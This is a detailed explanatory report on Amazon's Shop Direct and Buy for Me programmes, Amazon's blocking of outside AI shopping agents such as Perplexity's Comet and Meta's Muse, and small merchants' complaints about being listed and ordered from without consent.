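# Amazon's Shop Direct expansion and its fight with outside AI shopping agents

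## What happened in October 2026, and the background to it

Amazon's Shop Direct programme lists products that other companies sell on their own websites. In October 2026 news came that Amazon had expanded it to about 250 million products, from just over 100 million in March. Amazon wanted to keep shoppers coming to its site instead of using other companies' AI shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Catalog to Keep Shoppers Off AI Shopping Agents* (2026), which drew on reporting by the technology news site The Information. These agents are programs that look for goods on a person's behalf and may also order them. Amazon has moved to bar several of them from its site, including the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser and Meta's personal agent, Muse. Gehan reported a similar step against Google in *Amazon Locks Down Against Google’s AI Shopping Agents*. Meanwhile,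 Amazon's own agent buys from other companies' websites through an option called Buy for Me, and some of those businesses say they never agreed to it.

### What Amazon earns from a visit

A search for a rucksack on Amazon shows products that Amazon sells itself alongside products from marketplace sellers, independent businesses that account for about 61% of the units sold on the site. Amazon records the full price of its own rucksacks as revenue, but for a seller's rucksack it records only its commission and any storage and shipping fees. Some brands and sellers pay for positions near the top of the results, and Amazon counts that money as advertising revenue. Some shoppers belong to Prime, Amazon's paid membership, which includes fast delivery.

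An agent can disrupt this by buying the rucksack on Amazon without its user looking at anything, or by comparing many shops and buying from a shop other than Amazon. Amazon (2026) reported the income below for April to June 2026. The two right-hand columns are inferences from how each charge works.

| Source of income | April to June 2026 | Agent buys on Amazon, user sees no pages | Agent buys elsewhere |
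|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own online sales | $70.4bn | Safe, apart from impulse buys | Lost |
| Fees from marketplace sellers | $46.8bn | Safe, apart from impulse buys | Lost |
| Advertising | $19.8bn | At risk on store pages | Lost on store pages |
| Subscriptions, including Prime | $13.7bn | Safe | Safe until renewal |

Advertising is the only revenue line that shopping agents hurt even when Amazon makes the sale. Brands pay for prominent positions in the hope that people will notice their products. An agent instructed to find the cheapest waterproof rucksack under 30 litres has no reason to favour the one listed first, so advertisers have little reason to pay for that position.

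At about an eighth of Amazon's revenue outside AWS, its cloud computing business, advertising may look like something the company could afford to lose. It probably isn't. Amazon's results give no separate profit for advertising, but they do show that the North American and international businesses, which contain both the stores and the advertising, together earned $10.8 billion in operating income on $158.4 billion of sales. Advertising supplied $19.8 billion of those sales. So unless it costs Amazon around $9 billion a quarter to run, everything else in those two businesses, taken together, loses money. (The sum flatters advertising somewhat. Nobody would pay for a position in a shop that had no goods.)

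*Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $78.0 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. It notes that Amazon does not separate advertisements in its own store from those it sells on other websites or shows on its streaming service, Prime Video. Shopping agents don't affect the streaming advertisements, so only part of the total depends on people looking at store pages, and outsiders can't calculate how much.

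There is also no good evidence that Amazon has begun to lose advertising revenue to outside agents. Advertising growth fell from 26% in the second quarter of 2026 to 11% in the third, as the dispute over these agents was becoming public. Amazon attributed the drop mainly to moving Prime Day, its big annual sale, from July to June in most large countries. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts on 29 October that outside agents were not the cause and that few customers did much shopping through them yet. Jassy has an obvious interest in that answer, but the other figures fit it. Sales growth in North America also fell, from 16% in the second quarter to 6% in the third (Amazon, 2026), as would be expected after Prime Day moved. Agents that bought on Amazon while ignoring the advertisements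 would have hurt advertising revenue but left sales of goods mostly unchanged.

The effect on Prime is less clear. Members have already paid, so Amazon doesn't immediately lose subscription money when an agent buys elsewhere. Over a longer period, though, the membership works partly through habit, because people who have paid for delivery look on Amazon first. An agent has no such habit and can check every shop each time. But it would presumably count free delivery when comparing final prices, which would favour Amazon.

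All of this assumes that the agent's maker and the shop have no deal with each other. They could make one, with either side paying the other a commission. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, wrote that the blocking of Muse left open several questions, including how money will change hands and whether shoppers want agents at all. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reported that Shopify, which makes the software behind many merchants' own online shops, welcomed Muse while Amazon banned it. Shopify earns mainly from merchants' subscriptions and payment processing, so a sale through an agent is worth much the same to it as any other sale, which may be why it chose differently.

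When a shopper finds a rucksack through Shop Direct, another company makes the sale, and Amazon gets neither the price of the goods nor an ordinary marketplace sale. But the shopper still searches on Amazon, where it shows its advertisements, and doesn't need to ask an outside AI agent.

### How software reads a shop

To list a product it does not stock, Amazon needs the product's name, picture and price, and some idea of whether the merchant still has it. (From here on, "merchant" means a business that sells through its own website, whether or not it also sells on Amazon.) An outside agent needs the same information about products on Amazon. There are two common ways to get it.

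One is a product feed, a file or data connection through which the merchant supplies its catalogue. Many merchants already send feeds to search engines and other shopping services, often through specialist firms such as Feedonomics and Salsify. Amazon has accepted feeds from these firms for Shop Direct since March 2026, with prices and stock updated in real time. The merchant decides what the feed includes and can stop sending it.

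The other is crawling, the automated collection of information from web pages. A crawler requests a page much as a browser does, extracts the product's name and price from the code, stores them, and follows links to more pages. Crawling is attractive because it needs no help from the merchant, but the stored details are only as current as the crawler's last visit. If a merchant raises a price on Monday and the crawler doesn't return until Thursday, the stored price is wrong until then. Some retailers told The Information that they thought Amazon was gathering their listings with bots, and that shoppers sometimes saw out-of-date product details as a result. Crawling can be expected to cause such errors, though a badly maintained feed can cause them too.

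A website can ask crawlers to stay away. The usual means is robots.txt, a public text file in which the owner names automated visitors and lists the pages each should leave alone. Two lines are enough:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /products/
```

This is a request for a crawler named ExampleBot to stay out of the product pages. The file doesn't enforce the request, so a crawler that never reads the file, or reads it and ignores it, still gets the pages.

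The name in the first line corresponds to the user-agent string, a short label that a browser or bot sends with every request to identify itself. The website's owner can use this label to enforce a restriction rather than just request it, because the server can read the label and refuse to respond. But visitors set their own labels, so a bot can send the string of an ordinary browser and look like a customer. An agent that works inside a person's browser may also look like a customer because it sends that browser's normal string, even if nobody meant to deceive the site.

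A site owner who wants to keep out an agent that doesn't give its real name has to look for other signs, such as pages opened faster than a person could read them or many requests from one network address. The owner can also set puzzles that software finds difficult, though these annoy human customers too, or forbid agents in the site's terms of use and go to court. All of these take more effort than adding two lines to a text file, so how easily an owner can block agents depends largely on whether they identify themselves truthfully.

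### Reading, logging in and paying

"Shopping" by an agent covers at least three separate activities, and an owner might reasonably allow one and object to another.

Reading a website's public pages puts some load on its servers and may reduce the owner's audience, but it involves only information anyone can see, not customers' private details.

Acting inside a customer's account is different because the website treats every request from a logged-in browser as coming from the account holder. An agent working in the account can see past orders and home addresses, fill a basket, cancel a delivery or change a subscription.

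When an agent pays, it spends real money, and if it orders the wrong size, someone has to return the rucksack. Many small shops let a visitor pay without opening an account, but Amazon requires one. That account usually holds a stored card, so an agent that has logged in has few steps left before it can pay.

This creates an imbalance between the two sides of Amazon's position. Buy for Me reads a merchant's product information and pays on the merchant's website, using details from the customer's Amazon account. Amazon says it cannot see the customer's other orders with that merchant. An outside agent that orders on Amazon has to work inside the user's Amazon account, with access to whatever that account contains. When Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, it argued that automated buying undermined users' privacy and broke its terms of service, according to ChannelNews' *Amazon Under Fire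 For Listing Retailers’ Products Without Permission*. Critics replied that Amazon was doing something similar to independent shops by scraping their product data. That reply is strong on permission but weaker on privacy, because scraping public prices reveals nothing about any customer.

### Five questions about any shopping agent

Programs called "agents" differ in ways that matter to the owners of the websites they visit. Five questions cover most of these differences.

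1. Did the site's owner consent? The customer's permission is a separate matter, and both Amazon and its opponents tend to have that. Amazon wrote when it announced Buy for Me that "brands have the choice if they want to participate". Yet dozens of online retailers found that Amazon had listed their products without their knowledge, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) reported. A choice to leave is worth less than a choice to join, particularly to someone who doesn't know that there is anything to leave.

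2. Does the agent identify itself? An honest label lets the owner admit some agents and turn others away. It also makes the agent easy to block, which gives its maker a reason to leave the label off.

3. Whose account does it use? It may be the customer's account with the shop, an account that belongs to the agent's maker, or none. This settles what the agent can see. It also affects who has to deal with the consequences when an order goes wrong, or when the shop decides to suspend the account.

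4. What data does it hold? With Buy for Me, the merchant gets the customer's name and address and Amazon keeps a record of the order. An agent inside an Amazon account may be able to read years of purchases. Jassy counts knowledge of a customer's purchase history, address and payment details among the advantages of Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's own assistant, so an outside agent that could read the same things would have some of the same advantage.

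5. How can the owner refuse it? A merchant can switch off a feed and a website can turn away an agent that gives its name. Retailers who wanted to leave Buy for Me had to send Amazon an email, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission*. Against an agent that looks like an ordinary customer, the owner may have only its terms of use and a lawyer.

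### Main events, February 2025 to November 2026

- February 2025: Amazon introduces Shop Direct, by the account in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).
- April 2025: Amazon begins testing Buy for Me.
- July 2025: Amazon begins to bar outside agents from its site.
- November 2025: Amazon sues Perplexity over Comet.
- January 2026: Retailers object publicly to Amazon's listing their products without consent.
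- 9 March 2026: Amazon wins an injunction against Comet.
- 11 March 2026: Amazon opens Shop Direct to third-party product feeds, as PPC Land (2026) reported.
- May 2026: Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus becomes Alexa for Shopping.
- By September 2026: Amazon loses on appeal against Perplexity.
- September 2026: Meta launches Muse, and Amazon blocks it.
- 28 October 2026: PYMNTS relays the news of Shop Direct's expansion.
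- 13 November 2026: Reuters reveals an internal Amazon proposal for a database of nearly every product on sale, the World Product Graph, in a story that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*.

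## February to November 2025: Amazon begins listing and buying from other websites

On 11 February 2025, Amazon announced that some US customers would begin to see products it did not sell in their search results, each with a link to the brand's website, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mobile Shopping App Features Products From Other Sites*. The test covered only the Amazon Shopping app on iPhones and Android phones. Amazon labelled these listings "Shop brand sites directly" and was still using that label in November. By January 2026 it was calling the programme Shop Direct.

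CX Dive reported that customers in the test could tap a "See More" button in the results to see more listings from the same brand. If they picked something Amazon didn't sell, the app showed a notice that they were leaving Amazon and opened the brand's website, where they could buy it. Amazon took the product details from the brands' websites. It promised not to pass on customers' personal information when they followed a link, according to The Keyword's *Amazon tests a feature that directs shoppers to external brands’ websites*. After customers left Amazon, the brand's terms and privacy policy applied.

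Search engines and price-comparison sites have sent shoppers to other websites for years. It is odder for a shop to do this, because it sends away a customer who is ready to spend money. But someone searching for a product that Amazon didn't carry was fairly likely to leave anyway, and might have started the next search somewhere else. The risk for Amazon was that some of these people would otherwise have settled for a similar product from its own store. Amazon has published nothing that shows how many.

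Some of the linked websites used Buy with Prime, a checkout service that lets Prime members pay on another company's website with the details in their Amazon account. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Tests Feature Allowing Shoppers to Buy Directly From Brands* noted that members who followed a link to one of these websites would keep their Prime benefits there.

### How Buy for Me places an order

Amazon announced Buy for Me on 3 April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tests Agentic AI That Helps Customers Buy From Other Sites*. The customer stays in Amazon's app while Amazon's AI agent places the order on the merchant's website. The links continued to appear alongside it in the same part of the search results. When Retail Dive reported the launch, an Amazon spokesperson would not say whether Buy for Me might replace the links, only that the company was evaluating how customers responded to both,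 and Amazon went on to keep both.

A product qualified only if neither Amazon nor a marketplace seller currently offered it in Amazon's store. Some listed products met this condition but had only a link, and Amazon's announcements don't explain what made the others eligible. The searches Amazon suggested to customers in November 2025 were "Calpak backpack", "Jenni Kayne candle" and "Faherty sweater", which all name brands with their own online shops.

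Tapping an eligible product opened a page in the app that looked much like any other Amazon product page. Amazon built the page from public information on the merchant's website. In *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, Morton quotes an FAQ in which Amazon told merchants that they controlled the price and pictures, but that it might modify titles and descriptions for display in the app.

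Christoffel reported in *Amazon’s new ‘Buy for me’ feature is a wild AI innovation* that tapping the Buy for Me button brought up an estimated total, including delivery and tax. The customer then confirmed the delivery address, the tax and delivery charges, and the payment method on Amazon's ordinary checkout page. In the early version, an order could contain only one item and the agent could not use promotional codes, as Shapiro reported in *Amazon Tests AI-Powered 'Buy for Me' to Shop Other Retailers*. By confirming the order, the customer agreed to pay up to $10 more than the estimate, and Amazon had to ask again before charging more than that.

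The agent then completed the checkout on the merchant's website. Amazon wrote in its announcement that it did this by "securely providing the customer's encrypted name, address, and payment details". Encryption protects the details from anyone who intercepts or steals them, but the merchant still needs a readable name and address to post the parcel.

Amazon used two families of AI model to make the purchases: Nova, its own, and Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. It ran both on Bedrock, its cloud service for renting out AI models. Amazon did not say which model it used for which part of the purchase.

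According to *What is AmazonBuyForMe?*, an entry in Known Agents' bot directory, the agent runs a real web browser. It loads pages, runs their code, accepts cookies and fills in multi-step forms, much as a person would. The Information reported in January 2026 that most other companies had given up on this approach. Many websites had blocked browser agents as bots, and the agents that got through often shopped inaccurately. OpenAI had turned to direct data connections, through which a retailer sends product details and receives orders. These connections are more reliable, but retailers have to be persuaded to build them. Amazon's agent needed only a working checkout page, so Amazon could add merchants without speaking to them.

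The merchant received an order that looked normal except for the email address, which Amazon generated for that order. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores* describes how Amazon forwarded the merchant's messages to the customer and sent back the customer's replies. Amazon said it did this partly to spare customers duplicate promotional emails. The relay also hid the customer's real email address from the merchant.

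The merchant then sent the order confirmation, delivered the product, answered questions and handled returns and exchanges. The customer could track the order in Amazon's app, under a tab called Buy for Me Orders, but the merchant's returns policy applied instead of Amazon's. Amazon's A-to-Z guarantee, which protects people who buy from marketplace sellers, did not cover these orders, according to the advertising agency Clear Ads.

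### One notebook, bought two ways

Suppose a customer wants a particular notebook that Amazon doesn't sell. A small stationery shop sells it on its own website for $40, with $5 for delivery and 8% sales tax on the notebook, which makes $48.20 in all. (The shop and its prices are invented. The steps are the ones Amazon describes.)

If the customer clicks through to the shop's website, Amazon learns what they searched for and which link they tapped. The shop can then count the visit, show other notebooks, or offer a discount for joining its mailing list. To buy the notebook, the customer enters a name, postal address, email address and card number, and the shop charges the card $48.20. Amazon told merchants, in answers that EcommerceBytes reproduced, that it collects no data about what customers do on their sites after following a link. If so, Amazon may not know whether this customer bought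 the notebook. That would explain why Amazon, when it described the programme's success in March 2026, counted referrals to other stores and gave no figure for purchases.

With Buy for Me, the customer orders from Amazon's page and never sees the shop's website, so the shop has no chance to sell them anything else during the purchase. Once the customer confirms the total, Amazon's agent fills in the shop's checkout form. The shop receives the payment, the customer's name and postal address, and an email address that routes messages through Amazon.

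| Step | Click-through | Buy for Me |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Amazon holds the search and the tap | Amazon holds the search and the tap |
| Looking at the notebook | On the shop's page; the shop can record the visit | On Amazon's page; the shop sees no customer |
| Checkout | Customer gives all details to the shop | Customer confirms on Amazon; the agent enters the details on the shop's site |
| Payment | Shop charges $48.20 | Shop charges $48.20 |
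| Amazon's commission | None | None under the 2025 terms |
| Customer's email address | Shop has the real one | Shop has a relay address |
| Record of the order | Shop | Shop and Amazon |
| Returns | Shop | Shop |

Sources disagree about the payment row in the table. PPC Land's *amazon opens shop direct to third party feeds* reported that Amazon keeps the payment information and processes the transaction through its own systems, which would mean that Amazon charges the customer and then pays the shop. Amazon says the agent enters the customer's payment details at the shop's checkout, and a merchant's Reddit post, quoted by Morton, supports this. The merchant wrote that Amazon had "used the customer's credit card on our site" and complained that customers were disputing the charges with their banks. The merchant had to deal with those disputes, as it would if it had charged the cards itself.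 This is a single anonymous post, but it comes from a merchant describing its own orders, so the table follows it.

The $10 allowance matters more for a notebook than for a suitcase. Suppose the shop has raised the notebook's price to $48 since Amazon last read the page. With tax and delivery the total is $56.84, which is $8.64 above the estimate, so the agent may buy the notebook at a fifth more than the advertised price without asking. At $50 the total would be $59.00, and Amazon would have to check with the customer first. On a $400 suitcase the same allowance is 2.5% of the price. A percentage limit would have protected buyers of cheap items better, but an agent that asked about every fifty-cent change in delivery charges would not save customers much trouble.

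### What Amazon charged

Amazon took no commission on Buy for Me orders while it was testing the feature, according to Clear Ads. Amazon was still calling the feature a test in January 2026.

Amazon probably still takes no commission, because merchants who were already annoyed would have complained about a new one, but no source confirms this for late 2026. The latest account of the terms is from Schock (2026), in *Amazon Shop Direct*, published in German on 4 November 2026, which covers a free portal that Amazon had just opened for merchants. Schock found that Amazon mentioned no fee for taking part, though a merchant might have to pay a specialist firm to supply its catalogue. Schock does not address whether merchants who join for free might still owe Amazon a percentage of each sale.

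The merchant who wrote about card disputes also claimed that Amazon had listed the products "at a markup", which would mean it earned money less openly. But if the agent paid with the customer's card at the merchant's own checkout, the merchant would have received the full amount charged, and Amazon would have had no obvious way to keep a difference. If the merchant had recently cut its prices, an out-of-date price on Amazon's page would have looked like a markup. The post doesn't give enough detail to tell whether that is what happened.

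Amazon does earn money directly on some click-through orders. When a customer uses a merchant's Buy with Prime option, Amazon charges the merchant a service fee of 3% of the order's value before tax, which is $1.20 on the notebook alone. The fee isn't specific to Shop Direct, since the merchant would owe the same amount if the customer had come from a search engine, but it gives Amazon a reason to send people to merchants who use Buy with Prime. No available account indicates that Amazon ranks those merchants higher.

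A marketplace seller would have paid Amazon a commission on the same notebook. Sellers still have reason to stay in the marketplace when Amazon lists other merchants' goods for free, largely because a product is eligible for a free listing only while nobody sells it in Amazon's store. A seller who left the marketplace to get a free listing could lose it as soon as a reseller offered the same product, and would also give up the fast Prime delivery that brings in many of Amazon's customers. For a merchant who had never sold on Amazon, the offer was better, at least financially, though it had other drawbacks, such as having to provide customer service to people the merchant couldn't email directly.

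### From 65,000 products to more than 500,000

The number of products that customers could buy through Buy for Me rose from about 65,000 at launch to "over half a million", according to Amazon. The local television station WRTV dates the second figure to November 2025. WRTV puts the launch in February, but only the links started then, so the 65,000 figure must be from April. The number therefore grew roughly eightfold in seven months.

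Buy for Me was still tiny next to Amazon's own store. In April Amazon had counted 300 million items available with fast, free Prime delivery, and in November Buy for Me offered about one product for every 600 of those. It would have mattered mainly to people looking for one of the brands it covered.

The count also covers only what Amazon had listed, so the rise from 65,000 to 500,000 doesn't show that merchants wanted to take part or that customers were buying. An agent that uses ordinary checkout pages can add a shop without any work by the merchant, and many small merchants rent their shops from the same few software companies. Morton names Shopify, WooCommerce and Squarespace among the systems behind the shops that Amazon included. Shops on the same system have similar checkout pages, so an agent that can get through one Shopify checkout has a good chance with the next, which probably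 explains much of the growth.

Amazon reported a "positive customer response" but gave no number of orders. When WRTV asked for newer figures after the November announcement, Amazon could not provide any. The few public order counts come from merchants. One merchant quoted by Morton had received eight orders in a month, and another had let through about a dozen before blocking the rest. Both had complained publicly, so their shops may not be typical, and eight extra orders could be a good month for a very small business. The orders do show that the agent could complete a purchase on a real website. Surveys cited by Retail Dive at the launch gave some reason to expect slow demand, since most consumers were not comfortable with AI making purchases for them.

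The figure of half a million came out in November 2025, the same month that Amazon sent Perplexity a legal demand over Perplexity's shopping agent. PPC Land's *amazon deploys generative and agentic ai across shopping platform* reported both the figure and the demand, which was sent on 4 November.

### Consent, identity, accounts, data and refusal

In April 2025, Amazon said brands could choose whether to take part. Shapiro, writing about the launch, took this to mean that brands had to opt in, and told interested brands to contact Amazon. By January 2026, brands could clearly only opt out, since Amazon had never asked the merchants who spoke to Modern Retail for permission. No source establishes when Amazon began listing products without asking. It may have had brands' agreement for the first 65,000 products and dropped the requirement as it expanded, or it may never have asked anyone.

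The evidence on whether the agent identifies itself is better, but it comes from later. Two directories that website owners use to look up visiting bots list a user-agent string, or identifying label, for it. Known Agents gives the string as "AmazonBuyForMe", and Botcrawl's *Amazon Buy For Me* gives it as "Agent/AmazonBuyForMe". So the agent appears to identify itself at least some of the time. But the Known Agents data is from November 2026, and neither directory shows what the agent sent during the 2025 test. Known Agents adds that Amazon publishes no method for checking the label, so any other bot could use it.

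The directories disagree about whether the agent obeys robots.txt. Botcrawl lists it as doing so, while Known Agents does not expect it to. Known Agents had too little traffic from the agent to measure its behaviour. Its expectation seems to be based on the agent's type, because a program that acts for a particular person is often built to go where that person could go. Amazon's page for website owners explains how three of its other bots treat robots.txt but does not mention this one. By November 2026, about 8% of the 1,000 leading websites that Known Agents scans had nevertheless added a rule for AmazonBuyForMe to their robots.txt files.

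Merchants could identify Buy for Me orders more reliably by their relay addresses, which all ended in "buyforme.amazon", but those who didn't know this could easily miss it. The owner of Bobo Design Studio, a stationery business that became the best-known objector, complained in a video that she couldn't tell which orders came from Amazon.

The agent works from the customer's Amazon account but probably doesn't use an account with the merchant. Amazon says the agent supplies a name, an address, payment details and a newly made email address, which are the details a shop asks for at guest checkout. Amazon also says it can't see the customer's other orders with the merchant, which it could if the agent logged in to an existing account there. Amazon doesn't explicitly call the process guest checkout. If it is, a regular customer of the stationery shop who orders through Buy for Me will look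 like a new customer each time and will presumably earn no loyalty points.

Amazon holds data about what people buy through Buy for Me, but its assurances to merchants cover only some uses of that data. In the answers that EcommerceBytes reproduced, Amazon prohibits using this transaction data to make sourcing, stock or pricing decisions for its own store. This addresses an old fear among merchants that Amazon will see what sells and then sell it too. The prohibition doesn't mention advertising, product recommendations or decisions about which merchants to list next. Marieke van Bruggen, an early critic whom EcommerceBytes quotes, alleged without offering proof that the whole purpose of the feature was to inform Amazon's merchandising and target its advertisements. The published wording would permit the advertising use she described.

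Merchants could email Amazon to ask for removal, but as far as EcommerceBytes could establish, the request covered the links to their sites as well as the buying agent, so a merchant could not keep the visitors Amazon sent while refusing orders from the relay addresses. Merchants could also try to block the agent themselves, by having their servers reject requests labeled AmazonBuyForMe or, as one Shopify merchant did, by setting up an automatic rule against orders from the relay addresses. Neither measure would necessarily remove a product from Amazon, and a shop that blocked only the agent might have kept appearing in Amazon's search results with a button that no longer worked. Known Agents lists several other Amazon bots, including Amazonbot, which gathers web pages for services that include Amazon's shopping business, but no source establishes which of them collected the listings.

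## January to March 2026: merchants object, and Amazon opens product feeds

In the last weeks of 2025, small merchants began to notice Amazon's relay addresses in their orders. They shared their experiences on Instagram and Reddit, and on 6 January 2026 Modern Retail and Bloomberg reported on shops that Amazon had listed without asking them.

### Hitchcock Paper and Bobo Design Studio

Sarah Burzio's Hitchcock Paper, a stationery company in northern Virginia, received a flurry of these orders around Christmas. In the Bloomberg story, which ran as The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026), Burzio said she wasn't worried at first, because they were customers. Then people complained. One shopper had expected a stress ball the size of a softball. Hitchcock Paper sells only a smaller one, and the agent had bought that. As far as Burzio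 could tell, nothing was wrong with the order: it asked for a small stress ball and she posted a small stress ball. The mistake was on Amazon's page, which she hadn't written and couldn't correct, but the people who got the wrong Christmas presents wanted their refunds from her. (SiliconANGLE reported dozens of orders for a stress ball that the company doesn't sell. Burzio's own interview is the better source.)

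Burzio then tried Amazon's support lines. One representative asked for her seller account number. She had never had one, so the representative suggested that she open an account and pay $39 a month for seller support. Bloomberg doesn't report how long her listings stayed up.

Hitchcock Paper's warnings on Instagram helped alert Angie Chua, who founded Bobo Design Studio in Palm Springs, California, in 2016 and had deliberately kept it off Amazon. Over the holidays, Chua noticed orders for a single eraser or a single pen. She took them for fraud because people often test stolen card numbers on small purchases, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Twin Cities small business owners say Amazon’s AI lists their products* (2026). When she looked on Amazon, she found most or all of her catalogue there.

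Chua told Modern Retail that the listing for one vinyl sticker showed a pair of trousers, which Bobo has never sold (*Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products*, 2026). Chua initially posted that AI-generated pictures were to blame. Amazon says it doesn't generate AI images of brands' products, and Chua later called the trousers "a totally random stock image", so Amazon's software may have attached the wrong photograph.

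Amazon also listed products that were out of stock or that Chua had deleted from her shop, and customers ordered several of them. She cancelled some orders and refunded the buyers. Outdated crawl data explains why a deleted product would still appear on Amazon, but not how a customer could order it, because Amazon's agent still has to find the product at the shop's checkout. Amazon says it also confirms stock and price. Either that check failed or the shop's software was still accepting orders for products Chua thought were unavailable.

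Merchants could opt out by email, though Chua's first post said they couldn't. The address was on a help page that a merchant who had never heard of the programme had no reason to read. After Chua emailed, removal took several days, according to PaymentsJournal's *Retailers Fight Back Against Amazon’s AI Shopping Program*. She told Modern Retail that "shell" listings remained even then, with jumbled titles and descriptions made of keywords from her original listings. She worried that these would draw searches away from her own website, but no merchant has published traffic figures that would show whether this happened.

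Other removals seem to have gone more smoothly. Karla Hackman, a jewellery artist in Santa Fe, asked on a Saturday for her pieces to be removed, and they were gone by Tuesday.

### A wholesale contract and a password

Amanda Stewart of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing company in Salt Lake City, had ignored invitations from Amazon for years. After watching a video that Chua posted on 28 December, she searched for her brand on Amazon and found her whole catalogue of 4,000 products. She had received about 16 Buy for Me orders since November and had already shipped some of them.

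Stewart also sells goods from other independent brands, one of which forbids its retailers to sell on Amazon. When that brand found its products there, it contacted her, and she had to reassure it that she hadn't listed them. Many small brands put such a clause in their wholesale contracts. It's unclear whether Stewart had broken hers, since she had offered the goods only on her own website and Amazon had copied the listings from there. Modern Retail doesn't report that she lost the supplier, but a shop that depends on such brands could lose much of its stock before resolving this kind of dispute.

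Sammy Gorin, a New York artist who sells paper goods, keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, where retailers must supply a certificate before they can buy free of sales tax. When she tried Buy for Me, she was able to buy a product Amazon had taken from those pages. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, they would pay the wholesale price, and Gorin might owe the sales tax they hadn't paid.

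Amazon tells merchants that it builds listings from public information, which is hard to reconcile with Gorin's purchase. Nobody has explained how Amazon got the listing. The password may have hidden the pages but left the product data readable at another address, in which case the data was public only in the sense that a program could fetch it.

### How many merchants, and how much harm

Retail Gazette's *Amazon accused of listing goods from other websites without consent* (2026) cited a Financial Times report in which four more business owners said Amazon had listed their inventory without asking. Chua's survey had received 187 replies from other merchants by 6 January. Most respondents had seen an angry video about the programme, so the survey shows that the practice was widespread but not what share of merchants minded.

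At least one merchant didn't object. In Ecommerce Badassery's *368. Amazon Doubling Down on Shop Direct & Buy for Me Programs*, Jessica Totillo Coster, who advises small online shops, described a member of her community who had received 38 Buy for Me orders between October and January, all with accurate product details. The merchant was pleased to reach people who might not have found her otherwise. Her only suspicion was that Amazon would not keep the program free.

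The merchants who objected reported mostly small losses. One Reddit post that Morton quotes gives a chargeback rate of 28%, meaning the share of payments that customers had asked their banks to reverse. That was three or four customers out of about a dozen orders, and the merchant put the total exposure at under $10,000. Another merchant found that half of the buyers phoned to ask where their parcels were, apparently because Shopify's shipping emails didn't reach the relay addresses.

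Small losses can still matter to a very small business. Emily Johnson, a Minneapolis goldsmith, found that Amazon had described one of her silver rings as gold. She had the listing removed before anyone ordered, but a single order might have left her with an angry customer and an expensive ring to take back. Every owner who found a mistake also had to spend time on a programme they hadn't joined.

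Merchants also lost the chance to make themselves known to customers, even when orders went well. Brayan Montes-Tarazas, who owns the Denver art company YamzWorld, told WRTV that he got paid, but that the customers had no idea who he was as an artist. De Liu, a professor at the University of Minnesota's business school, told the Star Tribune that merchants in this position lose their digital storefront and become a warehouse.

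Amazon gave nearly the same reply to every publication. It said Shop Direct and Buy for Me were tests that helped customers discover products Amazon didn't sell and helped businesses reach new customers. It also said that it had received positive feedback and that it promptly removed any business that emailed to opt out. The 38 orders are some evidence that businesses did reach new customers. But Amazon didn't say how much of the feedback came from merchants, and its spokesperson, Maxine Tagay, didn't tell Bloomberg why it had enrolled sellers without notifying them. When EcommerceBytes asked about inaccurate listings, Amazon sent its general statement.

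### Project Starfish

Merchants and commentators soon connected the listings with Project Starfish, an internal Amazon effort known from documents leaked to Business Insider. Accounts of Starfish tend to mix the contents of those documents with conclusions people have drawn from them.

EcommerceBytes quotes a summary of the documents by Seller Labs, a company that writes about selling on Amazon. According to this summary, Amazon wanted to become "the ultimate source of product information for all products worldwide". It would collect data from 200,000 brand websites, fill gaps in its own product pages, rewrite titles and descriptions, and generate pictures and videos. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns for independent businesses, says Amazon created the project in 2023 and planned to crawl up to 200,000 businesses' sites during 2025.

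Seller Labs and ILSR both mention $7.5 billion in sales for 2025. Seller Labs attributes the sales to better product pages, which lead more visitors to buy, while ILSR ties them to a project whose key component was adding other businesses' products to Amazon. The first explanation is much more plausible. Sales of $7.5 billion spread over 200,000 outside websites would average $37,500 each a year, but Mochi Kids, with 4,000 products listed, had about 16 orders in two months. Most of the expected gain must have come from goods that Amazon already sold.

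Amazon has confirmed that it takes product information from merchants' websites and makes listings from it, which is what matters most to merchants. It doesn't mention Starfish in its replies to them.

The link between Starfish and Shop Direct's listings is an inference. PPC Land reported in January that affected sellers and industry observers had identified Starfish as the programme behind the listings, and by March it was stating the connection as fact. The connection may well be real, since the leaked plan matches the merchants' experience in both method and period. But Amazon could have built the listings with a separate system, and the summary of Starfish includes generated product images, which Amazon says it doesn't make for these brands. The picture of Chua's trousers can't settle the question, because nobody knows where it came from.

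### What changes when silence counts as consent

Amazon included merchants unless they opted out. Most people do nothing about most offers, particularly offers they haven't heard of, so most merchants were included before they had formed an opinion, whereas an opt-in rule would have left them out.

The opt-out rule also put the work on merchants, who have to discover the listing, find the right email address, wait some days and then check whether anything remains. Under an opt-in rule, Amazon would have had to find each merchant, explain the programme and wait for an answer. Discovering the listing is the hardest step for merchants. A Buy for Me order at least leaves a strange address in the merchant's order records, but a customer who follows a link looks much like any other visitor. EcommerceBytes asked Amazon how a brand could tell whether it was in the programme, and had received no answer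 when it published.

There is a reasonable case for including merchants unless they opt out. Search engines work this way, and the web would be nearly useless if they needed written permission for every page. Many merchants who would welcome free customers would never have answered an email from Amazon, and the one with 38 orders might have been among them. If most merchants gain a little and only a few object, including everyone and letting the few leave may do more good overall than waiting for replies.

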